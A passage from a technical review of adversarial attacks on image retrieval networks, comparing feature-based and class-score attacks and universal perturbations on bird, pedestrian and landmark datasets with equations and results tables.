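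An earlier method, PIRE, had already used a random start. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2019) introduced PIRE, which maximises the squared distance between the feature vectors of the clean and perturbed images. It needs the model's weights but no labels or gallery. Liu and colleagues tested it on photographs of buildings in Oxford and Paris, with a network fine-tuned on landmarks elsewhere. Bouniot and colleagues object that PIRE does not limit the size of the perturbation, which can become noticeable. Liu and colleagues' formula does include a limit, but they describe using the number of iterations to balance damage against visibility.

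### Using other images as references

An attacker who has other images can use them to choose which way to turn the query's feature vector. Bouniot and colleagues call these images guides. The attack moves the query away from a pushing guide, which shows the same person, and towards a pulling guide, which shows someone else.

They justify pushing with the triangle inequality. If $x_j$ is a true match and $g$ is a pushing guide, then for a distance $d$ between feature vectors,

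$$d(X', x_j) \ge d(X', g) - d(x_j, g)$$

Moving far from $g$ therefore guarantees some distance from every match close to $g$. This argument is sounder than the one based on the change of sign, because it doesn't require a complete reversal. It is weaker for classes with widely scattered images, and it doesn't determine the ranking, since the query may move into a region that contains no other person's images. Pulling the query toward one wrong image has the opposite weakness, because it may change only the first few results.

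*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (2019) introduced attacks with a single guide. In a comparison by Bouniot and colleagues, the iterative version reduced mAP to 0.21% under cosine similarity, about the same as the Self Metric Attack, which uses no second image. Bouniot and colleagues' Furthest-Negative Attack uses several pushing guides together with images of the person whose average feature vector is furthest from the query's. Under Euclidean distance, it reduced mAP to 0.53%, compared with 3.20% for the single-guide attack.

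Using the furthest person as the pulling guide was consistently more effective than using one chosen at random. Pulling alone was more effective than pushing alone only at budgets of 5 or more, and combining them was better than either. This fits the geometry above, in which the ranking depends on where the query is moved as well as how far it turns.

### The semantic similarity attack

Luo and colleagues combined pushing and pulling without using labels. Their semantic similarity attack takes a batch of images and, for each one, finds the image in the batch whose feature vector is least similar to that of the perturbed image. It then minimises

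$$\big[s_{own} - s_{other}\big]_+$$

where $s_{own}$ is the perturbed image's cosine similarity to its clean version and $s_{other}$ is its similarity to that least similar image. The subscript means that negative values count as zero. The gradient of $s_{own}$ is zero at the start, as in ODFA, but the gradient of $s_{other}$ generally is not. The pull therefore gets the attack moving without random noise.

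Luo and colleagues also give more weight to the term whose similarity is further from its target. A second version of the attack, SSAH, penalises changes to the image's coarse structure, which confines most of the perturbation to edges and fine texture, where people are less likely to see it.

The loss reaches zero once the perturbed image is as similar to the other image as to its own original. If the two clean feature vectors are at right angles and $f$ turns directly from one towards the other, this happens at 45 degrees, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. Stopping there is sensible for fooling a classifier with a small perturbation, and the attack did change the predictions of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for 98.56% of images. For retrieval, stopping there may be too early, because close matches could still rank above most of the gallery.

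Luo and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers rather than ranked lists, but in one experiment they transferred perturbations between different sets of classes. They computed SSAH perturbations on networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain tiny images of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and applied them to ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10. The attack succeeded on 16.87% to 19.14% of images, compared with 9.18% and 10.20% for random noise and 10.22% to 14.63% for universal perturbations computed without training data.

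Removing the class from the loss evidently did not make the perturbation transfer well. The surrogates also differed from the victims in architecture and in the size of their training images, so the new classes may not be the main reason for the poor transfer. The comparison included no class-score attack, so it doesn't show that feature attacks transfer better than class-score attacks here.

Luo and colleagues compared a feature attack, SSAH, with a class-score attack, Carlini-Wagner, on three commercial image-recognition services, using a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. On Tencent Cloud, SSAH succeeded on 37.98% of images and Carlini-Wagner on 21.71%. On Microsoft Azure, the figures were 18.70% and 13.82%. The training classes of these services are unknown, so the results concern transfer between models more than transfer to unseen classes.

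### Attacking the loss that trained the network

An attack can also raise the training loss of a network trained on distances between images. The contrastive loss penalises distance between two images of the same class and closeness between two images of different classes. The triplet loss compares an image's distance to a member of its own class with its distance to a member of another. Panum and colleagues perturbed images to raise these losses, which moves a query away from images of its own class.

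The gradient of the distance $d$ between two feature vectors contains the fraction $(f_X - f_{X_1})/d$. If the reference is the clean query itself, the fraction is 0/0 at the start of the attack. Panum and colleagues avoided this by making the reference the nearest image of the same class, and they also started from random noise.

The attacker must therefore know the query's true class and have another image of that class. Panum and colleagues chose this as the ideal situation for an attacker. The calculation uses no seen classes, even though the model was trained only on them.

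Their attack lowered Recall@1 on unseen birds from 59.1% to 3.9% for the network trained with the contrastive loss, using a small budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. ODFA with a budget of 2 lowered Recall@1 by only about five percentage points on a different model.

The true match may explain this difference, but so may the number of steps. Panum and colleagues took five steps of about 1 on the usual scale. If Zheng and colleagues used the same step settings for ODFA as for their other iterative attacks, a budget of 2 allowed only two or three steps, and the first would only have moved ODFA off its starting point.

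### QAIR, which uses only the returned rankings

All the attacks described so far compute gradients through a known network. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who can only submit images and see which images the system returns, without labels or similarity scores. The attacker aims to replace all of the first 16 results.

The attacker first builds a surrogate for the retrieval system. They submit an arbitrary image, pick 10 of the 1,000 results, submit those, and repeat this until the system has answered 1,111 queries. Each ranked list shows which of two images the system ranks closer to a third. The attacker trains a ResNet-50 on these comparisons and can then reuse the model for any number of attacks.

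This surrogate learns from the gallery, which contains the query's species in a test on unseen classes. The attacker therefore avoids the mismatch between seen and unseen classes without needing species labels.

To perturb a query image, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute a direction that moves the image's feature vector away from a weighted average of the original 16 results. The attacker then submits a version of the image shifted in that direction and uses the new ranking to decide how to change the pixels. The loss measures how much of the original list remains, with weights that fall by about half at each rank. The first result has half of the total weight and the sixteenth has none. If the weights were equal, moving the best match from first to tenth place would leave the loss unchanged, and the attacker would learn nothing from the new ranking.

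Li and colleagues tested QAIR on 100 images from the unseen half of CUB, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale) and at most 200 queries per image. On BN-Inception (an older convolutional network) trained with the Multi-Similarity loss, the attack lowered Recall@1 from 0.61 to 0.16, using an average of 93 queries per image. Across eight combinations of architecture and training loss, Recall@1 after the attack ranged from 0.07 to 0.24.

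Much of the effect came from the surrogate. With equal weights for all 16 results, Recall@1 fell to 0.59 using random directions, 0.36 using directions from a model pretrained on ImageNet, and 0.31 using directions from a stolen surrogate. The last two differ by five queries in 100, which could be chance, so training on the victim's gallery may have added little beyond ImageNet pretraining. With the stolen surrogate and rank-based weights, Recall@1 fell to 0.16.

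Feedback from the victim may also matter less than it seems. Li and colleagues report that a transfer attack without feedback, using a momentum-based version of the basic iterative method, reached 0.20.

QAIR counts an attack as successful when none of the original top 16 results remain in the top 16, and 69 of its 100 attacks succeeded. Recall@16 was still 0.56 after the attack, meaning that 56 queries returned at least one bird of the correct species. Only 31 attacks failed, so at least 25 of those queries must have lost all their original results and still returned a correct match. The test half of CUB has about 59 images per species, so the attack can replace one set of correct matches with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the gallery contains many relevant images.

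### What each attack requires

None of these attacks needs the label of a seen class. The table lists what else each attack needs to perturb a query. For every attack except QAIR, which uses a surrogate, these requirements are for an attacker working directly on the victim model.

| Attack | Victim's weights | Labels | Other images | Rankings from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODFA (Zheng and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
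| PIRE (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self Metric Attack (Bouniot and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Furthest-Negative Attack (Bouniot and colleagues) | Yes | Identities of the query and the guides | Several of the same person and of others | No |
| Semantic similarity attack (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | No | A batch of images | No |
| Attack on metric-learning losses (Panum and colleagues) | Yes | The query's true class | At least one true match | No |
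| QAIR (Li and colleagues) | No | No | One image to start from, then the returned results | 1,111 once, then up to 200 per image |

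## What the tests on unseen birds and pedestrians found

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of class-score attacks on unseen classes. They trained a retrieval network on 100 bird species and attacked queries from 100 others, using three class-score attacks and ODFA at the same perturbation budgets. The class-score attacks removed most of the network's accuracy at large budgets, even though the classification head had no output for the query's species. ODFA removed more, but only at budgets of about 8 or more.

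### Birds

The victim, a ResNet-50, had a Recall@1 of 44.53% on clean queries. The table gives Recall@1 in percent after each attack.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38.42 | 30.93 | 20.93 | 13.50 | 8.74 |
| Basic iterative | 37.61 | 26.49 | 13.50 | 9.91 | 8.88 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 41.64 | 34.35 | 18.48 | 12.74 | 9.60 |
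| ODFA | 39.26 | 26.18 | 7.95 | 2.97 | 1.81 |

At a budget of 16, the fast gradient sign method cut Recall@1 by about four fifths from its clean value, and ODFA cut it by 96%. The three class-score attacks were within a percentage point of each other.

A random ranking gives a baseline for judging the difference between 8.74% and 1.81%. Each query has about 58 correct matches among 5,923 other photographs, so a random order would give a Recall@1 of about 1% and a Recall@10 of about 9.4%. ODFA lowered Recall@10 from 82.24% to 8.76%, which is no better than random. The fast gradient sign method lowered it to 31.79%, so nearly a third of the attacked queries still had a bird of the right species among the first ten results.

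mAP fell from 19.51% to 1.72% under ODFA and to between 4.78% and 5.57% under the class-score attacks.

Zheng and colleagues did not test random noise at the same budgets. A change of 16 to every pixel is visible as slight grain and may by itself confuse a bird-retrieval network, especially one with a clean Recall@1 of only 44.53%. Some of the four fifths may therefore be unrelated to the class-prediction weights.

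### Small budgets and the number of steps

At a budget of 2, the basic iterative method was stronger than ODFA by 1.65 percentage points, or about 98 queries. At a budget of 4, ODFA was ahead by 0.31 points, or about 18 queries, too few to matter. If attacks based on the wrong classes were always at a disadvantage, ODFA should have been clearly ahead at both budgets.

The reversal may come from the geometry of the two-dimensional example above, where a small push based on the wrong class turned the unseen query more than the seen one. A simpler explanation is the number of steps. ODFA probably had only two or three steps at a budget of 2 and five at a budget of 4, and the first step in each case would have done little more than add random noise.

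If ODFA takes two steps of size 1 at a budget of 2, the first moves each pixel up or down at random and the second follows a useful gradient. The second step returns about half of the pixels to their original values, whereas the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full 2. At a budget of 16, ODFA takes twenty steps, so one wasted step has little effect.

Bouniot and colleagues found something similar with their Self Metric Attack, which also pushes the query away from its own clean feature vector. It needed a budget of at least 3 to match an attack that uses a second photograph of the same person. Neither experiment tested this explanation by varying the number of steps at a fixed budget, so the results at budgets of 2 and 4 are weak evidence about how well seen-class weights suit unseen queries.

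The basic iterative method also gained little from larger budgets. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 lowered Recall@1 from 13.50% to 8.88% with this method, and from 7.95% to 1.81% with ODFA. One possible reason is that the class-prediction weights cover only some of the feature directions that matter for ranking. Results on CIFAR-10, described below, suggest another.

### Pedestrians

Market-1501 contains photographs of pedestrians taken by six cameras on a university campus, and each person counts as a class. Zheng and colleagues trained on 12,936 images of 751 people and tested on 19,732 images of 750 others. They attacked a ResNet-50 like the one used for birds, which had a clean Recall@1 of 88.56%, and a stronger part-based model from 2018, which had 92.70%. The part-based model divides the image into horizontal strips and trains a separate classification head for each. The table gives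 Recall@1 in percent after each attack.

| Model | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fast gradient sign | 81.83 | 66.98 | 38.75 | 19.39 | 8.49 |
| ResNet-50 | Basic iterative | 81.06 | 61.19 | 28.12 | 16.27 | 10.87 |
| ResNet-50 | Iterative least-likely class | 83.94 | 69.63 | 29.90 | 11.73 | 4.87 |
| ResNet-50 | ODFA | 82.54 | 53.59 | 11.02 | 2.64 | 0.68 |
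| Part-based | Fast gradient sign | 88.12 | 84.17 | 73.16 | 56.59 | 37.11 |
| Part-based | Basic iterative | 88.03 | 85.30 | 79.57 | 76.22 | 73.04 |
| Part-based | Iterative least-likely class | 88.09 | 86.67 | 81.77 | 77.20 | 72.51 |
| Part-based | ODFA | 88.09 | 82.33 | 60.57 | 44.00 | 34.00 |

The ResNet-50 results resemble those for birds. ODFA is slightly less effective than the basic iterative method at a budget of 2 but much more effective from 4 upwards. At a budget of 16, Recall@10 was 14.31% under the least-likely class method and 2.88% under ODFA.

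At that budget, the best class-score attack reduced Recall@1 to 5% of its clean value for pedestrians and 20% for birds. The larger number of pedestrian training classes may be part of the reason. The differences between the weights of 751 pedestrian classes can span up to 750 of the 2,048 feature dimensions, while those of 100 bird species can span at most 99. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because at a budget of 8 the best class-score attack reduced Recall@1 to about the same share of its clean value in both cases, 32% for pedestrians and 30% for birds.

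Zheng and colleagues show two examples of what replaces the true matches after ODFA. A query of a person in yellow returned people in light-coloured shorts, and a query of a person in red returned people in purple along with pieces of background. None of the first ten results was correct in either case. The attacked queries evidently moved towards other gallery images, as an attack on a ranking requires.

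The perturbations also worked on a DenseNet-121 that the attacker had not used to compute them. Its Recall@1 fell from 89.96% to 10.24% and its mAP from 73.39% to 7.88%. Zheng and colleagues did not report the same test for class-score attacks, so the result does not show which kind of attack transfers better between networks.

The part-based model gave quite different results. At a budget of 16, the two iterative class-score attacks left Recall@1 at about 73%, removing only about a fifth of the clean accuracy. The fast gradient sign method left 37.11%, close to ODFA's 34.00%. ODFA's lead over the fast gradient sign method was larger at budgets of 8 and 12, at 12.6 points.

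One step did much more damage than twenty steps with the same objective, which is odd. The iterative attacks may have lowered the class scores with finely tuned changes that hardly moved the feature vector. The single step changes every pixel by the full 16, so any coarse noise might have much of the same effect on this model. Zheng and colleagues reported neither the class scores after the attack nor a noise baseline, which would have distinguished these explanations. They also did not explain how they combined the scores from the separate heads, and a poor combination would weaken the iterative attacks for reasons unrelated to whether the people were unseen.

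The effect of seen-class weights on unseen queries depends heavily on the model. At the same budget, the basic iterative method cut Recall@1 by 88% from its clean value on one pedestrian network and by 21% on the other, although both networks were trained on the same identities and tested on the same unseen ones.

### Independent tests on pedestrians

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* separately compares two kinds of attack on Market-1501, with a budget of 5 and the same rule for the number of steps. The victim was again a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier, with a clean mAP of 77.52%. An iterative attack on the class scores lowered mAP to 52.93%, while the same iterative method aimed at the distance between feature vectors lowered it to 0.37%. Even a single step of the feature attack lowered it to 7.05%, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference.

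The difference between the two attacks was much larger here than in the work of Zheng and colleagues, where, at a budget of 4, the basic iterative method reduced mAP to 43.02% and ODFA reduced it to 38.24%. One reason is that the feature attack in the newer comparison used more information. It perturbed each gallery image to move it away from a query image of the same person. This second photograph provides a useful gradient from the first step and directly targets the match that the attacker wants to break.

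That extra photograph is not essential, however, because the Self Metric Attack was about as strong without one at the same budget. The comparison is not exact, because the Self Metric Attack perturbed queries instead of gallery images and took more than twice as many steps.

Feature attacks also did more damage than the class-score attack when they were computed on other networks. In *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, iterative feature attacks computed on three other networks, all trained on the same identities, reduced the ResNet-50's mAP to between 24.72% and 38.68%. The class-score attack reduced it less than any of the three, even with full access to the ResNet-50.

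The paper's explanation is that a classification attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, which need not change its distance to other images much. Its diagram shows two perturbed images that cross a boundary together and stay close to each other. The experiment perturbed only one image of each pair, so this shared movement cannot explain the result. An image could still cross a boundary without moving far from its matches, and unseen identities may lie close to such boundaries because training never moved them away.

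The class-score attacks of Zheng and colleagues reduced Recall@1 on unseen pedestrians from 88.56% to as little as 4.87%. Bouniot and colleagues did not test class-score attacks, which they regard as "not exploitable" for pedestrian retrieval because the ranking ignores class information. That claim is too strong given the drop in Recall@1.

In their re-run, ODFA was weaker than published. Its weak result under cosine similarity, discussed in the previous section, recurred on DukeMTMC-reID, a dataset with 702 training identities and 702 others for testing. With a budget of 5, ODFA lowered the mAP of a classification-trained network from 67.64% to 65.89% under cosine similarity, and from 64.85% to 39.43% under Euclidean distance. ODFA was also less effective under cosine similarity against networks trained with the triplet loss, on both datasets.

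Bouniot and colleagues also found that every attack except ODFA was effective at larger budgets, whereas Zheng and colleagues reported that ODFA reduced mAP to 0.72% at a budget of 16. The implementation difference discussed above may also explain this disagreement. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests at a budget of 5, the Self Metric Attack reduced mAP to 2.53% or less for every combination of dataset, training loss and distance. ODFA is therefore a poor representative of feature attacks in general, and the original bird table may understate how much weaker class-score attacks are than a good feature attack.

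### More datasets in the journal version

Zheng and colleagues revised their paper twice. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2020) again argues for attacking features. The journal version, *U-Turn*, extends the evaluation to five retrieval datasets and includes queries that the system processes at several image sizes. Its code covers Market-1501, CUB, a food dataset, and photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. According to the journal abstract, ODFA consistently had a higher success rate than classifier attacks.

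*CNN Image Retrieval in PyTorch* (layumi, 2019) provides code and results for the landmark tests on GitHub and reports how ODFA affected networks with one of two architectures. The table gives the retrieval scores in percent.

| Network | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, one image size | 86.24 | 0.80 | 90.66 | 3.00 |
| ResNet-101, several image sizes | 88.2 | 2.24 | 92.5 | 4.78 |
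| VGG16, one image size | 85.24 | 0.64 | 86.28 | 1.85 |

These clean scores are much higher than the bird network's, so ODFA also succeeds against stronger retrieval models. Using several image sizes gave only slight protection. The table on GitHub omits the perturbation budget and has no results for class-score attacks on the landmark networks.

A consistent lead on five datasets makes it less likely that the result on birds was a fluke. But testing on more retrieval datasets does not explain the lead if the query's class is absent from training in all of them.

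### The comparison with identical classes

To check whether ODFA's advantage was specific to unseen classes, Zheng and colleagues also attacked classifiers on CIFAR-10, where the training and test images belong to the same ten classes. The first was a 20-layer ResNet, trained on 50,000 small photographs and tested on 10,000 others. On clean images, its top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class has the highest score) was 93.14%, and its top-5 accuracy (the share for which the correct class is among the five highest) was 99.76%. The table gives both accuracies in percent after each attack.

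| Accuracy | Budget | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely class | ODFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 2 | 31.60 | 15.50 | 43.87 | 57.00 |
| Top-1 | 4 | 23.94 | 4.98 | 8.41 | 27.58 |
| Top-1 | 8 | 20.16 | 4.74 | 0.13 | 1.81 |
| Top-1 | 16 | 14.95 | 4.74 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Top-5 | 2 | 89.58 | 81.93 | 92.73 | 88.07 |
| Top-5 | 4 | 81.65 | 52.14 | 80.20 | 53.55 |
| Top-5 | 8 | 75.18 | 29.00 | 57.24 | 12.62 |
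| Top-5 | 16 | 67.55 | 21.47 | 45.58 | 0.76 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that ODFA was competitive on CIFAR-10 but not clearly superior, and took this to suggest that its strength is specific to unseen classes. In the top-1 results, ODFA was the weakest of the four attacks at a budget of 2, and the least-likely class method was slightly stronger even at 16. Zheng and colleagues explain that ODFA lowers the correct class's score without raising any other class's score, so at small budgets the correct class often still ranks first.

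The top-5 figures suggest otherwise. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than ODFA at a budget of 2, the two attacks were nearly level at 4, and ODFA lowered it far more at 8 and 16. The bird table shows the same pattern, yet here every test image belonged to a class that the network had been trained on. A second classifier, a WideResNet-28, gave a similar result. At a budget of 16, ODFA left a top-5 accuracy of 1.29%, while the best class-score attack left 16.25%.

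Top-5 accuracy is closer to a retrieval measure because it depends on how far down the correct answer falls. Even when every class was seen in training, a class-score attack can succeed by moving the correct class from first place to second, and further steps then mainly strengthen the new top class. This could also explain why the basic iterative method gained little from larger budgets on birds.

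Under the basic iterative method, top-1 accuracy stopped falling at 4.74%, and was exactly that at budgets of 8, 12 and 16. This is probably because the attack lowers the score of the predicted class rather than the true class. The network misclassified 6.86% of the clean images, and for those images, lowering the wrong class's score can make the true class the top prediction. The accuracy floor is 69% of the clean error rate. For the WideResNet-28 the ratio was 70%, with a floor of 2.71% and a clean error rate of 3.86%.

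If this explanation is right, the floor is a small example, within a closed set of classes, of an attack failing because it started from the wrong class. The basic iterative method would then probably have done better on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, which an attacker could often supply when the set of classes is known.

### Absent classes or the wrong objective

According to Zheng and colleagues, class-score attacks are weak in retrieval because the query's class is missing from the classification head and because the attacks target class scores instead of the ranking.

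Their experiments cannot show how much each reason contributes, because both apply to the retrieval tests and neither applies to CIFAR-10.

| Query's class | Success measured by class prediction | Success measured by ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Present in training | CIFAR-10 | Not tested |
| Absent from training | Impossible, since no available class is correct | CUB and Market-1501 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison also uses different images and a different network. Its photographs are 32 pixels wide, while the bird photographs were cropped to 256 by 256, and its ten classes include things as different as aeroplanes and frogs. A perturbation budget of 8 is also not equally challenging on the two datasets. Any of these differences could change how the four attacks rank.

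The missing control is to attack seen-class and unseen-class queries on the same retrieval network and score both by ranking. For birds, a researcher could hold out ten photographs of each training species from training as one test set, and use ten photographs of each unseen species as another of the same size. Testing on the training photographs themselves would be unfair because the network has already fitted them closely.

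The researcher would then run the same class-score and feature attacks on both sets and compare the share of clean Recall@1 that each attack leaves. Seen-class queries may be harder to attack in general, since training has separated their species from the others. The feature attack measures that general difference because it does not use the head. It should start from random noise to avoid ODFA's problem with the first step.

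Suppose the feature attack leaves 4% of clean Recall@1 for both seen and unseen species. If the class-score attack leaves 20% for both, the difference in objectives explains the whole gap between the attacks on unseen species. If it leaves 6% for seen species and 20% for unseen ones, most of that gap comes from the species being unseen.

A second control would also keep the query the same, by attacking one from a seen species with and without that species' row in the head. Without the row, the attack would have to start from the most likely of the remaining 99 species, as it does for an unseen bird. Any loss of strength would come from the missing row alone, because the feature vectors and the gallery would be identical in both cases.

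The reverse test, adding a row for an unseen species by averaging the feature vectors of its photographs, is harder to interpret. The row would show the attacker where the true matches lie, which is the same kind of information a feature attack gets from a second photograph. Any improvement in the class-score attack could come from that information rather than from having a class to attack.

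## One perturbation learned on seen classes and applied to unseen ones

The attacks in the previous section computed a new perturbation for each bird or pedestrian image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every query image. If the query's class is absent from the attacker's training images, that class had no influence on the pattern, so the attack works only if the change that disrupts retrieval for the seen classes also disrupts it for the new one.

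### Fitting one pattern to many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for classifiers. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern $v$ and takes the training images in turn:

1. If adding $v$ already changes the network's prediction for the image, leave $v$ as it is.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image across a class boundary.
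3. Add that change to $v$, and shrink the result if it exceeds the perturbation budget.

The algorithm loops over the images until $v$ changes a chosen share of the predictions. Most later methods instead take gradient steps on the average loss over a batch of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues learned a perturbation with a budget of 10 from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, an average of ten per class. On six networks, the perturbation changed the predictions for 77.8% to 93.7% of new photographs, all from the same 1,000 classes.

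A short calculation gives reasons for and against success on other classes. Let $h_i$ be the gradient of the loss for image $i$ with respect to its pixels, and split it into a part $m$ that all images share and a part $r_i$ specific to the image's class. To a first approximation, the pattern $\delta$ raises the loss of a new image by

$$\delta\cdot m + \delta\cdot r_{new}$$

The attacker fits $\delta$ to the average of $h_i$ over the seen classes. The class-specific parts partly cancel in that average, and should cancel more completely with more classes. What remains is fitted to the boundaries between seen classes, and could help or hinder the attack on an unseen class.

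Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence that perturbations for different images have a large shared part. For each of many photographs, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. The directions of these perturbations clustered in a small subspace. A random perturbation within its 100 leading dimensions changed the predictions for nearly 38% of other photographs, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length. An optimised universal perturbation of that length changed the predictions for 85%, so an attacker gains a lot by choosing a good direction within the shared subspace.

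A pattern fitted to only 500 photographs still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions, but this effect could come entirely from classes included in the fitting. The 500 photographs cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, and those classes could account for up to half of the test photographs. A pattern that fooled 60% of those and none of the others would also reach 30%. Separate rates for covered and uncovered classes would show whether the pattern works on new classes.

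In a universal feature attack, the attacker looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that moves the feature vector far on average across images. For an image $i$ with Jacobian $A_i$, this movement is roughly $A_i\delta$. The network is still trained on the seen classes, and the images still come from them.

### Perturbations for one class or a few

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute a pattern for a single class directly from the network's weights, without any images. They remove the activation functions and replace maximum pooling with average pooling, which turns the network into one linear map from pixels to class scores. Row $u_j$ of that map gives the effect of each pixel on the score of class $j$. The pattern for class $j$ among $K$ classes is

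$$\delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i - u_j\Big)$$

It lowers the score of class $j$ relative to the average score of the other classes. This corresponds to the earlier push on the feature vector when the other classes share the remaining probability equally.

On five ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10, these patterns changed 34% to 52% of predictions, compared with 8% to 10% for random patterns. They are weaker than attacks computed for each image, mostly because they use one linear map for every image. On VGG-16, an attack that linearised the network around each image and aimed at the nearest other class succeeded on 99.43% of images. Success fell to 96.23% when the attack aimed at the average class instead, and to 46.00% when it used one linear map for every image. Success also varied by class, from below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes to above 80%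 for 37.

The formula is undefined for an unseen bird species because that species has no row $u_j$. An attacker could substitute the row of the predicted seen species, but that brings back the problem of the wrong class.

The substitution might matter little if a pattern made for one class also works on others. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate pattern on the images of each CIFAR-10 class, with a budget of 8. Each pattern cut accuracy on its own class to around 10% or less. They report that such a pattern "still attacks other classes very effectively", but give no figure.

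In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) trained a perturbation with a budget of 10 on 5 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and measured its effect on test images from all 100 classes.

| Images used to train the pattern | Accuracy on the 5 classes (%) | Accuracy on the other 95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| The 5 classes only | 2.0 | 16.8 |
| Both groups, with a penalty for disturbing the other 95 | 16.4 | 53.1 |

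The pattern removed 97% of the accuracy on the five classes used to train it and 76% on classes whose images were not used. This is a demanding test because, with only five classes, the class-specific parts of the pattern have little chance to cancel out. The last row shows that this transfer is not inevitable. When Zhang and colleagues trained the pattern to spare the other classes, those classes kept most of their accuracy, but the attack on the chosen five was somewhat weaker.

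The pattern was learned without these 95 classes, but the classifier had been trained on them and had learned boundaries around all of them. In retrieval of unseen birds, the network has not been trained on the species either. The CIFAR-100 result therefore supports the idea of shared directions but does not show how well these directions work for classes around which the network never learned a boundary.

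A universal pattern can also fail on some classes for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. On CIFAR-10, one pattern trained on all ten classes cut a network's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, but in Benz and colleagues' breakdown by class, accuracy on birds did not fall, probably because the pattern pushes all images towards "bird". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same tendency on ImageNet, where the network assigned most perturbed images to a few dominant labels. In retrieval, such a pattern would move many queries into the same region of feature space, which would ruin the results for most unseen species but could spare any already in that region.

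### Breaking neighbour relations in landmark retrieval

Li and colleagues, who developed the universal perturbation described in the background section, compared three objectives for attacking retrieval. They are a different team from the one behind QAIR. All three objectives use K-means clusters instead of class labels. K-means groups photographs with similar feature vectors.

The label-wise objective treats each cluster as a class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the clusters and then fitted a pattern that lowers the score of each image's own cluster. The pair-wise objective works on distances instead. For a perturbed image with feature vector $f'_i$, it minimises

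$$\big[\alpha + d(f_j, f'_i) - d(f_k, f'_i)\big]_+$$

where $f_k$ comes from the image's own cluster, $f_j$ comes from the furthest cluster, and $\alpha$ is a margin. This reverses the usual triplet loss and draws the image towards what it least resembles. The list-wise objective extends the reversal to a whole ranking of cluster centres, with more weight on the top positions.

They fitted the patterns to 1,691 photographs from a Flickr collection of landmarks and tested them on landmarks in Oxford and Paris. They attacked three convolutional networks, each with two ways of pooling its features (MAC takes the maximum, GeM a generalised mean). The table gives the percentage of the clean retrieval score lost, averaged over the test sets and two measures.

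| Victim | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47 | 44.35 | 48.33 |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51 | 54.12 | 56.88 |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80 | 66.94 | 67.96 |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60 | 62.64 | 63.72 |
| ResNet-101, MAC | 31.27 | 59.71 | 62.60 |
| ResNet-101, GeM | 23.76 | 66.69 | 68.47 |

For the last model, the label-wise pattern reduced mAP on Oxford from 86.24% to 68.45%, while the list-wise pattern reduced it to 31.73%. On VGG-16 the choice of objective hardly mattered. In the per-image attacks on pedestrians, the disadvantage of class scores also depended heavily on the network. The pair-wise pattern had most of the effect of the list-wise one, so the gain comes mainly from targeting distances between images and less from considering the whole ranking.

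In one example, the label-wise pattern made a query image of a building return images of dogs. With the other two patterns, the query returned mostly sculptures and oil paintings. All three patterns had evidently moved the query far from any building, which is farther than an attacker needs to move it if a similar church would also count as a wrong result.

A mismatch in image size can weaken a universal pattern as much as a mismatch in classes might. Retrieval systems accept images of many sizes, so Li and colleagues randomly resized the images and the pattern during training. Without this step, at a fixed size of 362 pixels, the loss in retrieval performance that the pattern caused for VGG-16 with GeM pooling fell from 63.72% to 25.87%.

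They also tried their method on Google Images with 100 queries from the two cities. On average, 62.85% of the original results disappeared after the attack. The test had no random-noise control, and some results might have changed under any alteration of the query.

These results are the closest published evidence for a universal pattern in retrieval of new classes, but they don't isolate the effect of the classes being new, because Li and colleagues did not report how the patterns performed on held-out photographs of the training landmarks. Two landmarks also usually differ more than two species of sparrow, so shifting an image's embedding in a generally useful direction may separate a landmark from its matches more easily than it would a bird.

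### One perturbation per attribute

*Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models* (Shafiee and Elhamifar, 2022) proposes a way to build a perturbation for a class without any images of it. The attack targets zero-shot classifiers, which recognise an unseen class from a written or numerical description. In CUB, each species is described by scores for 312 attributes, such as a red wing or a spotted belly.

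The attacker learns one pattern $u_a$ for each attribute and combines them into a pattern for class $c$:

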